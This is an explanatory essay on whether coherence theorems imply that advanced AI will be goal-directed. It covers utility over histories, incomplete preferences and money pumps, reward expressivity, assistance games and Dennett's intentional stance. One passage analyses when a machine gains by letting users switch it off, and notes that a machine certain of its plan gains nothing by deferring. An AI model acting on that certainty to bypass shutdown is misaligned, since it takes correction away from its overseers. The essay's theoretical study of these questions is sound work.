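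The construction also weakens the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Shah imagines a function over histories that mistakenly assigns 1 instead of 0 to a history in which he stubs his toe. This error leads only to a stubbed toe. The warning is much more plausible for functions that describe goals but are wrong about a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

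### States and histories

The fruit trader and the twitching robot both behave pointlessly, but only the trader looks irrational, because the two examples treat different things as outcomes. In the fruit example, an outcome is a state, namely which fruit the trader holds and how much money it has. The post *a confusion about preference orderings* explains that this assumes only states can be better or worse, and that the agent has no preferences about which states it passes through on the way or in what order.

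If outcomes are whole histories, the trader's swaps need not be a mistake. Keeping the apple all day is one history, swapping three times and ending up with the same apple is another, and the trader may simply prefer the second. Similarly, people who pay to fly to Paris and then pay again to fly home have not been money-pumped, because they wanted to visit Paris and come back.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes, provided the agent has preferences between lotteries over them, so it doesn't settle which kind of outcome to use. If the outcomes are histories, no series of actual choices can reveal circular preferences. Someone might choose an apple over a banana on Monday, a banana over a cherry on Tuesday and a cherry over an apple on Wednesday. These choices don't conflict, because Monday's banana and Tuesday's banana belong to different histories.

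Some behaviour can't be explained by any utility function over states. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent that values only the state at some final time, in a world without chance. Suppose the agent can reach either of two final states, X or Y, from each of two starting points. If it steers to X from one and to Y from the other, no strict ranking of X and Y explains both choices. Indifference between X and Y could explain them, but not if the agent also gave something up each time to get there.

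However, a utility function over states leaves out much that people care about. Someone who wants to win at chess without cheating cares how the winning position came about, but the pieces on the board look the same whether or not they cheated. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have a utility function over states. If the coherence argument allows preferences over histories, its conclusion is true of everything and so is no evidence of danger. Restricting the argument to preferences over states gives the conclusion some content, but then it needs a separate reason to think that AI will care only about states.

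### Whether coherence pushes systems towards goals

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence still bears on what AI will do, because a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without making any other behaviour impossible. She also argues that a system can look coherent to an observer and still be incoherent, if its behaviour doesn't serve the preferences it really has.

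Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. These choices could still fit a utility function over histories, perhaps because the program likes agreeing to things. But if it actually prefers the user to have a membership, a better membership, and money, and weights these differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to make the weights consistent. Doing so will change its purchases.

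Such a change could happen because the system corrects itself, because its designers or training correct it, or because it loses out to more coherent competitors. Grace expects the new system to resemble the original. A creature that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated such as riding a dolphin. A creature that no longer works against itself also has more effect on the world. A company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans wastes much of its effort, even if none of them sabotages the others.

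This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the twitching robot shows that coherence has no practical consequences. But Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. Some odd preferences escape this pressure because they are already coherent. An example is a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The pressure on it to change would come from its owner, who has refused to pay $13 for a red ball on another day and then finds that on Tuesday the creature bought one for $15.

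Grace herself raises a harder problem, which is what counts as a preference inside a system. She answers with an example of two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying each other's company, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but only the second contains a conflict, and it is likely to drive off once the couple resolve it. The example is persuasive because we already know that people have preferences. In a comment under Grace's essay, Richard Ngo objected that someone first has to explain what it would mean for a real system to maximise utility in a stronger sense than the behavioural one, which applies to every system. He saw this as a bigger gap than the lack of a better argument for AI becoming coherent.

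AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) finds some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, but only "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". Grace and Shah therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Shah's title originally used "imply", but he changed it to "entail" at Grace's suggestion, because people often use "imply" to mean only that something becomes more probable.

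### Ruling out the strange utility functions

Another reply is that the twitching robot's utility function is too complicated to take seriously. In 2019 Ronny Fernandez proposed calling a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough to predict a robot that always twitches. A program that models the whole world and applies a utility function that rewards twitching is longer and predicts nothing more. A good chess program's moves are much easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

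This excludes the robot but not the chess program, as a definition of goal-directedness should. But it separates them by requiring simplicity, and the axioms contain no such requirement. Shah also worried that the test depends on how much an observer knows. Many people without technical training have no better way to predict a laptop than to treat it as wanting something, but that gives them no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

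Yudkowsky made a different objection in a 2026 comment under Shah's post. He thought the construction missed the point of the original argument because, although a preference for histories full of pointless trades is logically possible, he expects reinforcement learning in almost any environment to eliminate it. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score and changes to score better. If the score depends on later results, strategies that run in circles will do badly. Yudkowsky thinks evolution has done something similar to animals, and that this is why they mostly act as if they had ranked desires in daily life.

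Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this was a perfectly good argument but not a coherence argument. He divides the case for danger into two claims, that an AI will care about outcomes and that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will seek power. He thinks coherence bears only on the second. Yudkowsky supports the first in his comment by predicting how developers will train AI. Byrnes lists two other possible reasons to expect it, competition between AI systems and competition between motives inside one system. He strongly expects powerful future AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, though he knows of no proof that it must.

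To show that the first part is needed, Byrnes described a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care about the pretend money. They only want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers, so they ignore obvious chances for profit. Another commenter replied that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who did care about money. That may well be true of a market, but the argument relies on competition, so it applies only where a system loses influence by ignoring money.

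Yudkowsky's comment is a strong objection to using the twitching robot as a forecast, but a much weaker defence of the step from coherence to goals, because it relies entirely on training rather than coherence. Training also doesn't remove every preference over histories, since it acts only on what affects the score. A program that loses points for going in circles will tend to stop, but an odd preference that doesn't affect the score can survive. If the scoring penalises cheating even when cheating wins, training will favour a program that prefers to win without cheating, which is itself a preference over histories.

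### When neither option is better

Shah's construction is also a problem for the first step of the coherence argument. If histories count as outcomes, some utility function fits every system's behaviour, so no system can lose anything by lacking one. The claim that agents without a utility function follow dominated strategies is substantive only when the outcomes are fixed in advance, as with the fruit. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved the claim even then.

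Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers on AI had cited. Dominated strategies appear in neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's. Dutch book arguments do show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can lose money for certain, but they place no limits on what anyone prefers. The remaining arguments are money pumps, which are not theorems because each depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

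Thornley considers completeness the crucial axiom. It says that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. He gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You might prefer neither. If you found them exactly equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make you prefer that pot. For many people, the extra dollar wouldn't make them prefer the egg, so the egg and the album are unranked.

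A money pump for such preferences works as follows. Call the egg A, the album B, and the same egg with a small scratch A−. You prefer A to A−, but B is unranked against both. You start with A. A dealer offers you B for it, and you accept, since you don't prefer A to B. The dealer then offers you A− for B, and you accept again, since you don't prefer B to A−. You now have a scratched egg when you could have kept the unscratched one.

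Your preferences didn't require you to accept either trade, however, because you didn't prefer what you were offered to what you already had. Thornley therefore proposes a rule against choosing any option you consider worse than one you have already turned down. You turned A down when you traded it for B, and A− is worse than A, so under this rule you keep the album.

The rule blocks every money pump of this kind, and Thornley shows that it never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose you can keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. The rule could make you act against your preferences only if it forbade B, because you prefer A to B, and left you with C, although you prefer B to C. But then, by transitivity, you would also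 prefer A to C, so you would have foreseen that moving on would leave you worse off and kept A.

The fruit trader could save its penny by refusing every offer, but it would then have to turn down a cherry for an apple when it prefers the cherry. Circular preferences therefore force an agent either to take a loss or to act against what it wants. Preferences that leave some options unranked don't, so money pumps are a much better argument against circular preferences than against incomplete ones.

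The rule requires only that an agent remember its past choices, but it does make the agent's later choices depend on them. Two people with identical preferences might both own the album, and the one who gave up a perfect egg for it will refuse to trade it for a scratched egg, while the other might accept. An observer who saw only these last choices might think the two had different preferences. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes the same idea as refusing any action that, together with one's earlier actions, would complete a money pump.

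Gustafsson discusses the same pair of trades, which the philosopher Ruth Chang had suggested in 1997, and thinks that they do count against incomplete preferences. He relies on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at some point depends only on the options that can still be reached from there. Once you hold B, the perfect egg is no longer available, so it should not affect your decision. Since B and A− are unranked, it is rational to take either. Incomplete preferences would therefore permit a rational person to trade A for B and then B for A−, even if they knew about both trades in advance.

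If separability is a requirement of rationality, Thornley's rule is irrational. But coherence arguments about AI are predictions about behavior rather than claims about how agents ought to choose. A system that remembers what it turned down can avoid the loss without acting against its preferences, and it is hard to see why a capable system would ignore that memory to satisfy a philosophical principle. So even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, that gives little reason to expect advanced AI to have complete preferences. This also affects the arguments for other axioms because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences.

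Some defenders of coherence arguments cite the complete class theorem, a result from statistics that does concern dominated strategies. Suppose a walker has to decide what to do before knowing the weather. Taking an umbrella is worth 3 in rain or sunshine. Going without one is worth 5 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and staying at home is worth 2 either way. Staying at home is dominated, because taking the umbrella is better in any weather. Neither taking the umbrella nor going without it is better in both rain and sunshine. Taking it has the highest expected value if the chance of rain is above 40 per cent, and going without it does if the chance is below that. The theorem generalises this result. If no other policy dominates a policy, there are probabilities for which it maximises expected utility.

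Thornley answers that the theorem starts from complete and transitive preferences. The example assumes the numbers 3, 5, 0 and 2 from the start. A walker who can't rank staying dry with a heavy bag against getting wet with free hands has no such numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem can derive a walker's probabilities from the absence of dominated policies, but it can't derive the ranking of results, which is what the dispute is about.

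One critic commented under *There are no coherence theorems* that Thornley would need stronger arguments against completeness and against other possible ways of showing that incomplete preferences lead to loss. This is a fair objection, since defeating the known money pumps doesn't rule out a better one. Thornley partly answers it by arguing that his rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences, because that argument covers any series of trades that meets his three conditions. An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming could still regret an early trade, but we could blame its ignorance instead of its preferences.

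### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

The coherence argument also assumes that a capable system will remove every weakness that someone could exploit. The philosopher Adam Bales examines this assumption in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) and argues that a system's avoiding exploitation does not show that it maximises expected utility. Avoiding exploitation can have disadvantages of its own, and a system has a reason to accept them only if exploitation would be worse.

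The fruit trader loses money only if it meets a dealer who knows its preferences and makes the right offers in the right order. If the trader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting such a dealer each year, and would lose $100 before noticing, its expected loss is ten cents a year. Checking its preferences for circles among millions of combinations of goods could easily cost more. And if the trader breaks the circle by no longer preferring cherries to apples, it will turn down swaps that it would now welcome.

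Shah's qualification that a system might not bother to fix some mistakes therefore matters. A system can also be extraordinarily skilled without taking every possible gain. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* gives the example of chess programs that consider only legal moves. They never try to hack their way out of the game, even when that would win, and they still play far better than any human.

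Exploitation matters more for an AI system that deals with millions of people, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others, and users can tell each other about it. If 10,000 people each took $100 from the fruit trader, it would lose a million dollars, and its owner would soon pay someone to fix the problem. But this gives owners a reason to fix only the weaknesses that people find and profit from. An agent that can't rank the egg and the album doesn't have such a weakness if it remembers which one it gave up.

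## Agents whose objective is incomplete, divided or unknown to them

Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album can still act with a purpose. They will lock both away, pay to repair either, and refuse to swap the album for a cup of tea, but no single utility function describes what they want. Economists and AI researchers have studied several kinds of agent that pursue goals without a single, settled, known utility function.

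### Several utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can describe incomplete preferences. One option is at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. As before, L(o) is the probability that lottery L yields outcome o:

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o)u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)u(o) for every u in the set.

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proved that, for any finite number of outcomes, such a set exists whenever preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. If the set contains only one function, the result reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

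Suppose a collector cares about what things would sell for and about what they mean to the family, and two functions capture these concerns:

| Option | Market function | Family function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 2 |
| Scratched egg | 9 | 1 |
| Album | 1 | 10 |

Both functions rank the unscratched egg above the scratched one, so the collector prefers it. They rank the album and either egg in opposite orders, so the collector has no preference between them. Averaging the functions would produce a complete ranking, but the result depends on the weights, and the collector has no exchange rate between the two concerns that would set them. With equal weights, the unscratched egg gets 6 and the album 5.5. If the family function counts three times as much, the egg gets 4 and the album 7.75. Both averages preserve the collector's preference for an unscratched egg, but they also add a ranking between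 the album and the egg that the collector doesn't have.

The collector still has to choose. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield find it very plausible that a rational agent who knows the outcomes must pick a maximal option, meaning one that is not worse than any other on offer. If all three items are available, the collector may take the egg or the album but not the scratched egg. If only the scratched egg and the album are available, the collector may take either.

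The collector's preferences don't determine which maximal option they take. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that tossing a coin every time can lead to a series of choices that loses money, and that deliberately selecting one option avoids the loss. An observer also learns less from each choice because, as *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2021) points out, several options can be maximal at once. Seeing the collector take the album therefore doesn't show that they prefer it.

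The model is more demanding when the options include gambles. If the collector could also choose a watch that scores 4 on both functions, the collector would prefer neither the egg nor the album to the watch, since each scores below 4 on one function. But a coin toss between the egg and the album has expected utilities of 5.5 and 6, so the collector would prefer the toss to the watch.

The treatment of gambles is also open to dispute. Suppose a coin toss has put the egg in one of two sealed boxes and the album in the other, and the left box also contains a dollar. If the dollar adds 0.1 to the market function and nothing to the family function, the left box has an expected score of 5.6 on the market function and the right box 5.5, while both score 6 on the family function. The collector must therefore take the left box. Under prospectism, a theory by the philosopher Caspar Hare, the collector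 considers every way of filling the gaps in the preferences and reaches the same answer.

Bales and colleagues reject prospectism in favor of Competitiveness, a principle that permits any action whose result would be no worse than the alternatives' however the world turned out. The collector doesn't prefer an egg and a dollar to an album, or an album and a dollar to an egg. So the right box is no worse however the coin landed, and Competitiveness permits taking it. The principle has some appeal, because the collector would have no reason to take the left box after learning how the coin landed, whichever way that was. But both boxes have the same chance of holding the egg. Over a hundred such choices, a machine that always took the left box would end up with about as many eggs and albums as one that always took the right, plus a hundred dollars. That seems a good reason to prefer the set of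 functions, at least for an agent that makes many decisions.

### A committee whose members each have a veto

Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, suggest thinking of the utility functions as a person's several "rational selves", all of whom must agree before the person prefers one option to another. John Wentworth, whose toy coherence theorem appears in the previous section, once proposed modelling real systems this way, as committees of subagents. Each subagent maximises its own utility function and can veto any change, so the committee makes a change only if no member loses by it.

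Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders swap goods only when both sides agree, and nobody can make the market as a whole trade in circles at a loss. But its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past trades. Two markets with the same total goods could respond differently to the same offer, so no utility function over those totals describes them both.

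Describing an agent by a set of functions is different from claiming that it is a committee. Dubra and colleagues' theorem lets us attribute a set of objectives to the collector without assuming that the collector's brain contains a market part and a family part. A market, by contrast, does contain traders with their own objectives and lacks only an objective for the whole.

Wentworth later argued, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that such a committee tends to turn into a single maximiser. The example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and give the toppings these utilities:

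| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree in advance to drop these two vetoes. The pair would then rank every topping, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

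Whether John and David both gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that on 10 evenings they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on 40 evenings they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, David's total is 130 and John's is 60. Without them, John's total rises to 130 but David's falls to 110, so David won't sign.

The solution is to make the contract partly random. John gives up his veto for certain, while David gives up his with probability one in four. On average they still eat anchovy on 40 evenings, but the 10 mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings. David can now expect 140 and John 70. If the draw leaves David's veto in place, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked, but a utility function can assign them equal value, because every other topping is either better than both or worse than both.

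*Why Not Subagents?* presents this argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and lists several assumptions. John and David must be able to bind themselves before any offers come. They must agree on one contract among the many that would benefit both, since bargaining can break down. They must also expect the same offers. If David thought pepperoni offers were far more common than John did, they might find no probability acceptable to both, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement instead.

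Differences in belief cause a further problem, as an example in Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows. Suppose two members agree on the best and worst outcomes, with utilities of 1 and 0, but disagree about a third outcome and about the weather. One gives rain a 10 per cent chance and the third outcome a utility of 0.1, and the other gives them 30 per cent and 0.4. Averaging their expected utilities produces a compromise with a 20 per cent chance of rain. But in the compromise, the third outcome has a utility of 0.325 if it rains and about 0.23 if it doesn't, even though neither member's utility for it depends on the weather. Averaging therefore doesn't produce an ordinary maximiser whose values are independent of its beliefs.

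Thornley, whose rule for incomplete preferences the previous section described, has another objection. A single system that looks ahead can plan to accept anchovy and then swap it for pepperoni, without completing its preferences. A system that doesn't look ahead never notices what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

This objection is good for a system like the collector, which can follow its own plan, but weaker for a committee of independent members. Once the anchovy had arrived, David would veto the pepperoni, so John would need a binding promise. Wentworth's essay concedes that the members are oddly short-sighted when they trade but not when they sign agreements, and suggests that a designer, evolution or training might choose the preferences in advance. In that case, the pressure to merge comes from whatever shapes the system, and developers who wanted incomplete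 preferences could try to preserve them.

Real markets are also some evidence that merging isn't easy. The essay notes that most economists think most markets have no single utility function, and that anyone who could arrange the missing contracts should be able to charge for doing so. If those economists are right, either the contracts are hard to arrange or people are missing a chance to make a great deal of money.

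### Goals that a reward cannot express

A designer can have a definite goal and still be unable to state it in the form a learning program uses, which in reinforcement learning is usually a reward function. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards.

The hypothesis is hardest to defend for Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the latest step. For example, a robot receptionist might alternate between two desks and greet each visitor in English or Welsh. Its owner wants a different language at each desk but doesn't mind which desk gets which. The robot's state is which desk it is at, so a Markov reward consists of four numbers: E₁ and W₁ for greeting in English and Welsh at desk 1, and E₂ and W₂ for desk 2.

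- Acceptable policies earn E₁ + W₂ or W₁ + E₂ per round.
- Unacceptable policies earn E₁ + E₂ or W₁ + W₂ per round.

The two acceptable policies earn the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies earn 10 each, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. Therefore, no choice of numbers makes both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

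Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found this obstacle in an environment with two states and two actions. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason. A Markov reward makes certain actions best in each state, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal, however it combines them. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only optimal policy. If all three moves are equally good, always playing rock is also optimal.

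Abel and colleagues also checked how common such goals are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that expressed them, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact shares mean little for real tasks because the environments were tiny and artificial, but the results show that inexpressible goals are not confined to a few contrived examples.

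A single acceptable policy is easier to express as a reward function when it gives one fixed action for each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does so by giving one point for each action that follows the policy and deducting one for any other. Like Shah's similar construction for the twitching robot, this is unhelpful because the designer must already know what the program should do in every state.

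The receptionist's owner has two simple options. One is to give the robot memory by adding the language it last used to its state, then reward it for switching. The other is to keep two scores and require that at least half the greetings be in English and at least half in Welsh. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies using several rewards at once, which can express strictly more than one reward can.

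*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. It treats a goal as preferences between lotteries over histories. If these preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u over histories. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises u, though computing it may require remembering the entire history.

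A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, about time, which Bowling and colleagues call Temporal γ-Indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on t but not on A or B. If A is 10 better than B and γ(t) is 0.9, A must be 9 better than B after t. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures or remove it, but can't reverse it. When γ(t) is always 1, the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely futures the extra step delays.

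The receptionist's owner violates this axiom because the greeting at desk 1 reverses the owner's preference at desk 2. The owner prefers Welsh at desk 2 after an English greeting at desk 1, and English after a Welsh one. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences fit a Markov reward, with γ as the discount on later rewards, if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

Some goals break one of the original four axioms instead. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can without exceeding an energy budget on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses exactly the budget, while plan B earns 10 but goes one unit over, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the company carries out its chosen plan or stays parked, which earns nothing and uses one unit less than the budget. With B, the company meets the budget on average and earns an average of 5. With A, it earns an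 average of only 2.5, so its preference reverses, which violates independence. A goal that leaves some outcomes unranked, like the collector's, violates completeness, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that using a reward function rules out such goals.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that the truth of the reward hypothesis depends on whether "goals and purposes" must obey the five axioms. The example of the receptionist's owner makes it hard to insist on the fifth. The owner wants a different language at each desk, and a utility function over histories can state this exactly, but the robot can't compute a reward for it from its latest step alone. A developer who uses a Markov reward anyway has given the robot a different objective from the one intended, however well the training works.

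### A machine that has to find out what it wants

In an assistance game, the designer doesn't have to write the objective down. The game has two players, a person and a machine, and the person's utility function determines the machine's payoff. The person knows this function, but the machine doesn't. The machine starts with a probability for each function the person might have and updates these probabilities by watching what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version in 2016 called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

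Suppose a machine assigns a 60 per cent probability to its user preferring tea and 40 per cent to coffee. The right drink has a utility of 10 and the wrong one 0, so bringing tea has an expected utility of 6 and bringing coffee 4. If asking first reduces the utility by 1 and always gets an honest answer, asking has an expected utility of 9, so the machine asks.

The machine's objective is well defined even though the user's preference is unknown to it. The user's taste is a hidden fact about the world, like the dirt that the vacuum cleaner's sensor might miss. Each combination of taste and drink has a definite utility, and the machine maximises the average utility over the tastes. This makes it an ordinary expected utility maximiser with incomplete information.

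This distinguishes the machine from the collector, which also has two utility functions but has no weights for them, so more information wouldn't help it. The machine's probabilities serve as weights, so it can compare any two actions at any time, which means its preferences are complete from the start.

Uncertainty about the objective can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the machine thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected utility of 2. If the machine waits and the user stops the plan whenever it is bad, the expected utility is 6. But if the machine becomes certain that the plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the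 assistance game by defining each act as a pair of what the machine does and whether it shuts down.

All this assumes that the user has a utility function. Bales and colleagues think incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life. If the user is like the collector, no single utility function represents their preferences, and a machine that became confident in one would be attributing preferences to the user that they don't have. A designer could make the machine infer a set of functions instead, but then the machine's objective would be incomplete too, and it would need a rule for choosing when the user has no preference. The user's preferences might also change, perhaps because of what the machine does, and then the designer has to specify which preferences count.

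The machine can go wrong even if the user's preferences are complete. If the right function isn't among those it considers, the machine won't learn it from any amount of evidence. Similarly, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* says that inverse reinforcement learning may produce poor results if the person's preferences don't fit a reward function. Suppose the receptionist robot learns by watching a human who uses English at desk 1 on some days and at desk 2 on others, always with Welsh at the other desk. If the robot considers only Markov rewards and assumes that the human acts optimally, it will conclude that both languages are equally good at both desks. It may then speak Welsh at both, which the human never did.

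Scale is also a problem. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so multiplying a coffee drinker's function by ten doesn't change that person's choices. But it changes what the machine does when it can't ask. Coffee would then have an expected utility of 40, against 6 for tea, and the machine would bring coffee to someone who probably wants tea. Watching the user make choices can't settle how to compare the functions. The designer has to decide that, and so still supplies part of the objective.

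### Goals, knowledge and planning in separate components

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed that an agent need not do its own planning, as each agent described so far does. He thinks people are too quick to picture future AI agents as single indivisible things, as humans are. He divides agency into four parts. Someone making tea has a goal (a cup of tea), the capacity to act (hands and legs), knowledge of the situation (where the kettle is) and the capacity to plan (working out that they should go downstairs and put the kettle on).

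People already split goals, knowledge, planning and action between them. A life coach supplies planning but relies on the client for the goal and the facts. A management consultant often supplies planning and knowledge of the industry, while the client supplies the goal and carries out the advice. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which is to do what the patient would have wanted. A company has a legal purpose but no mind, so its board plans on its behalf.

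AI systems can divide agency in the same way. A route planner takes a starting point and a destination and returns directions, without favouring any destination. A more general planner would take any goal and a description of any situation, and return an action likely to serve the goal. The goal could be specified by a written instruction or by a separate program trained to recognise good outcomes. Other software would pass information between the parts.

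A system that combines a planner with a separate component storing its goal may have an objective as clear as any maximiser's. That objective belongs only to the system as a whole, because the planner has no goal and the component that stores the goal can't pursue it. If someone replaces the written instruction, the system starts steering towards something else, although the planner hasn't changed. The planner can therefore be skilled at planning without wanting anything, though arguments about dangerous AI often treat the two as coming together.

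It is much less certain that developers could keep the parts separate in a very capable system. People can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to burgle it, so planning for a goal one doesn't share is clearly possible. But Cotton-Barratt allows that training might accidentally give a strong general planner its own goals, or that its developers might put some in, and either could distort its plans. Splitting the parts also takes extra work, because someone has to give the planner the detailed information it needs about the situation. If a single system is cheaper or works better, companies will have a reason to build that instead.

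## Agency judged by how well a goal predicts behaviour

Someone watching a system from outside often can't tell whether it stores a goal in a separate component, or stores one at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging the system from its behaviour alone. He argued that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it will do. Later researchers turned this idea into formulas that measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour.

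### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways for a chess player to predict a computer opponent's next move:

- The physical stance relies on the laws of nature and the machine's physical state. In principle, someone could trace the effects of typing in a move through every circuit until the reply came out, but the calculation would be hopelessly long.
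- The design stance relies on knowing how the machine is meant to work. Someone who has the program can follow its instructions and arrive at the same move, as long as nothing is broken.
- The intentional stance ignores both the circuits and the program. The player assumes that the machine wants to win and knows the position, works out the best move, and expects the machine to make it.

People can switch between stances as their purposes change. An opponent would take the intentional stance towards a chess computer, an engineer redesigning it would take the design stance, and someone repairing it would take the physical stance. By 1971 the best chess computers were so complex that even their designers could hardly predict their behaviour from the program, so an opponent could use only the intentional stance.

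Every stance except the physical one fails under some conditions. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But knowing its design doesn't help predict what it will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium. The intentional stance fails in a similar way when a system is badly designed for its goal, because the best move for that goal is then a poor predictor of what the system does.

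Under Dennett's intentional stance, an observer attributes to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs and what it has had the chance to learn. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, without knowing anything about its brain or training. If it walks towards the cat, we first suppose that it hasn't noticed the cat, and stop assuming that it is rational only if such explanations keep failing.

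Everything would pass this test if any correct prediction counted, so Dennett requires that attributing beliefs and desires to something give us predictions we didn't already have. His example is the lectern in a lecture hall. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match.

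We predict people's behaviour from their goals all the time. Dennett imagines an observer who overhears a woman on the telephone. The person she is talking to will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks them to pick up some wine. The observer can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate the movements of a huge number of particles, including those that made the car brake at a junction five miles away. The observer can ignore the junction because the driver would have taken another route home if that one had been blocked.

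Dennett thinks the Martian would be missing a real pattern in human behaviour, an idea he returned to in *Real Patterns* (1991). *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* explains that Dennett's standard for a real pattern is compressibility, meaning that someone can use the pattern to describe the data more briefly than by listing them in full. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is a matter of fact.

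### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) apply the test to three of Dennett's examples. One is a thrown stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a particular curve. Newton's laws give the curve directly, so assuming a goal adds nothing to the prediction.

A thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described as reacting or as having a goal, and the two descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. The first is "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the second is "keep the temperature close to the setting".

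The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's unity condition helps explain why the thermostat is a weaker case than an animal. Bennett argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that an animal may look for food in many ways, each set off by different sensations, and that the goal of finding food shows what these have in common, while an account of the animal's physiology probably won't. A simple thermostat has one way of warming a room, so a single mechanism already explains everything it does.

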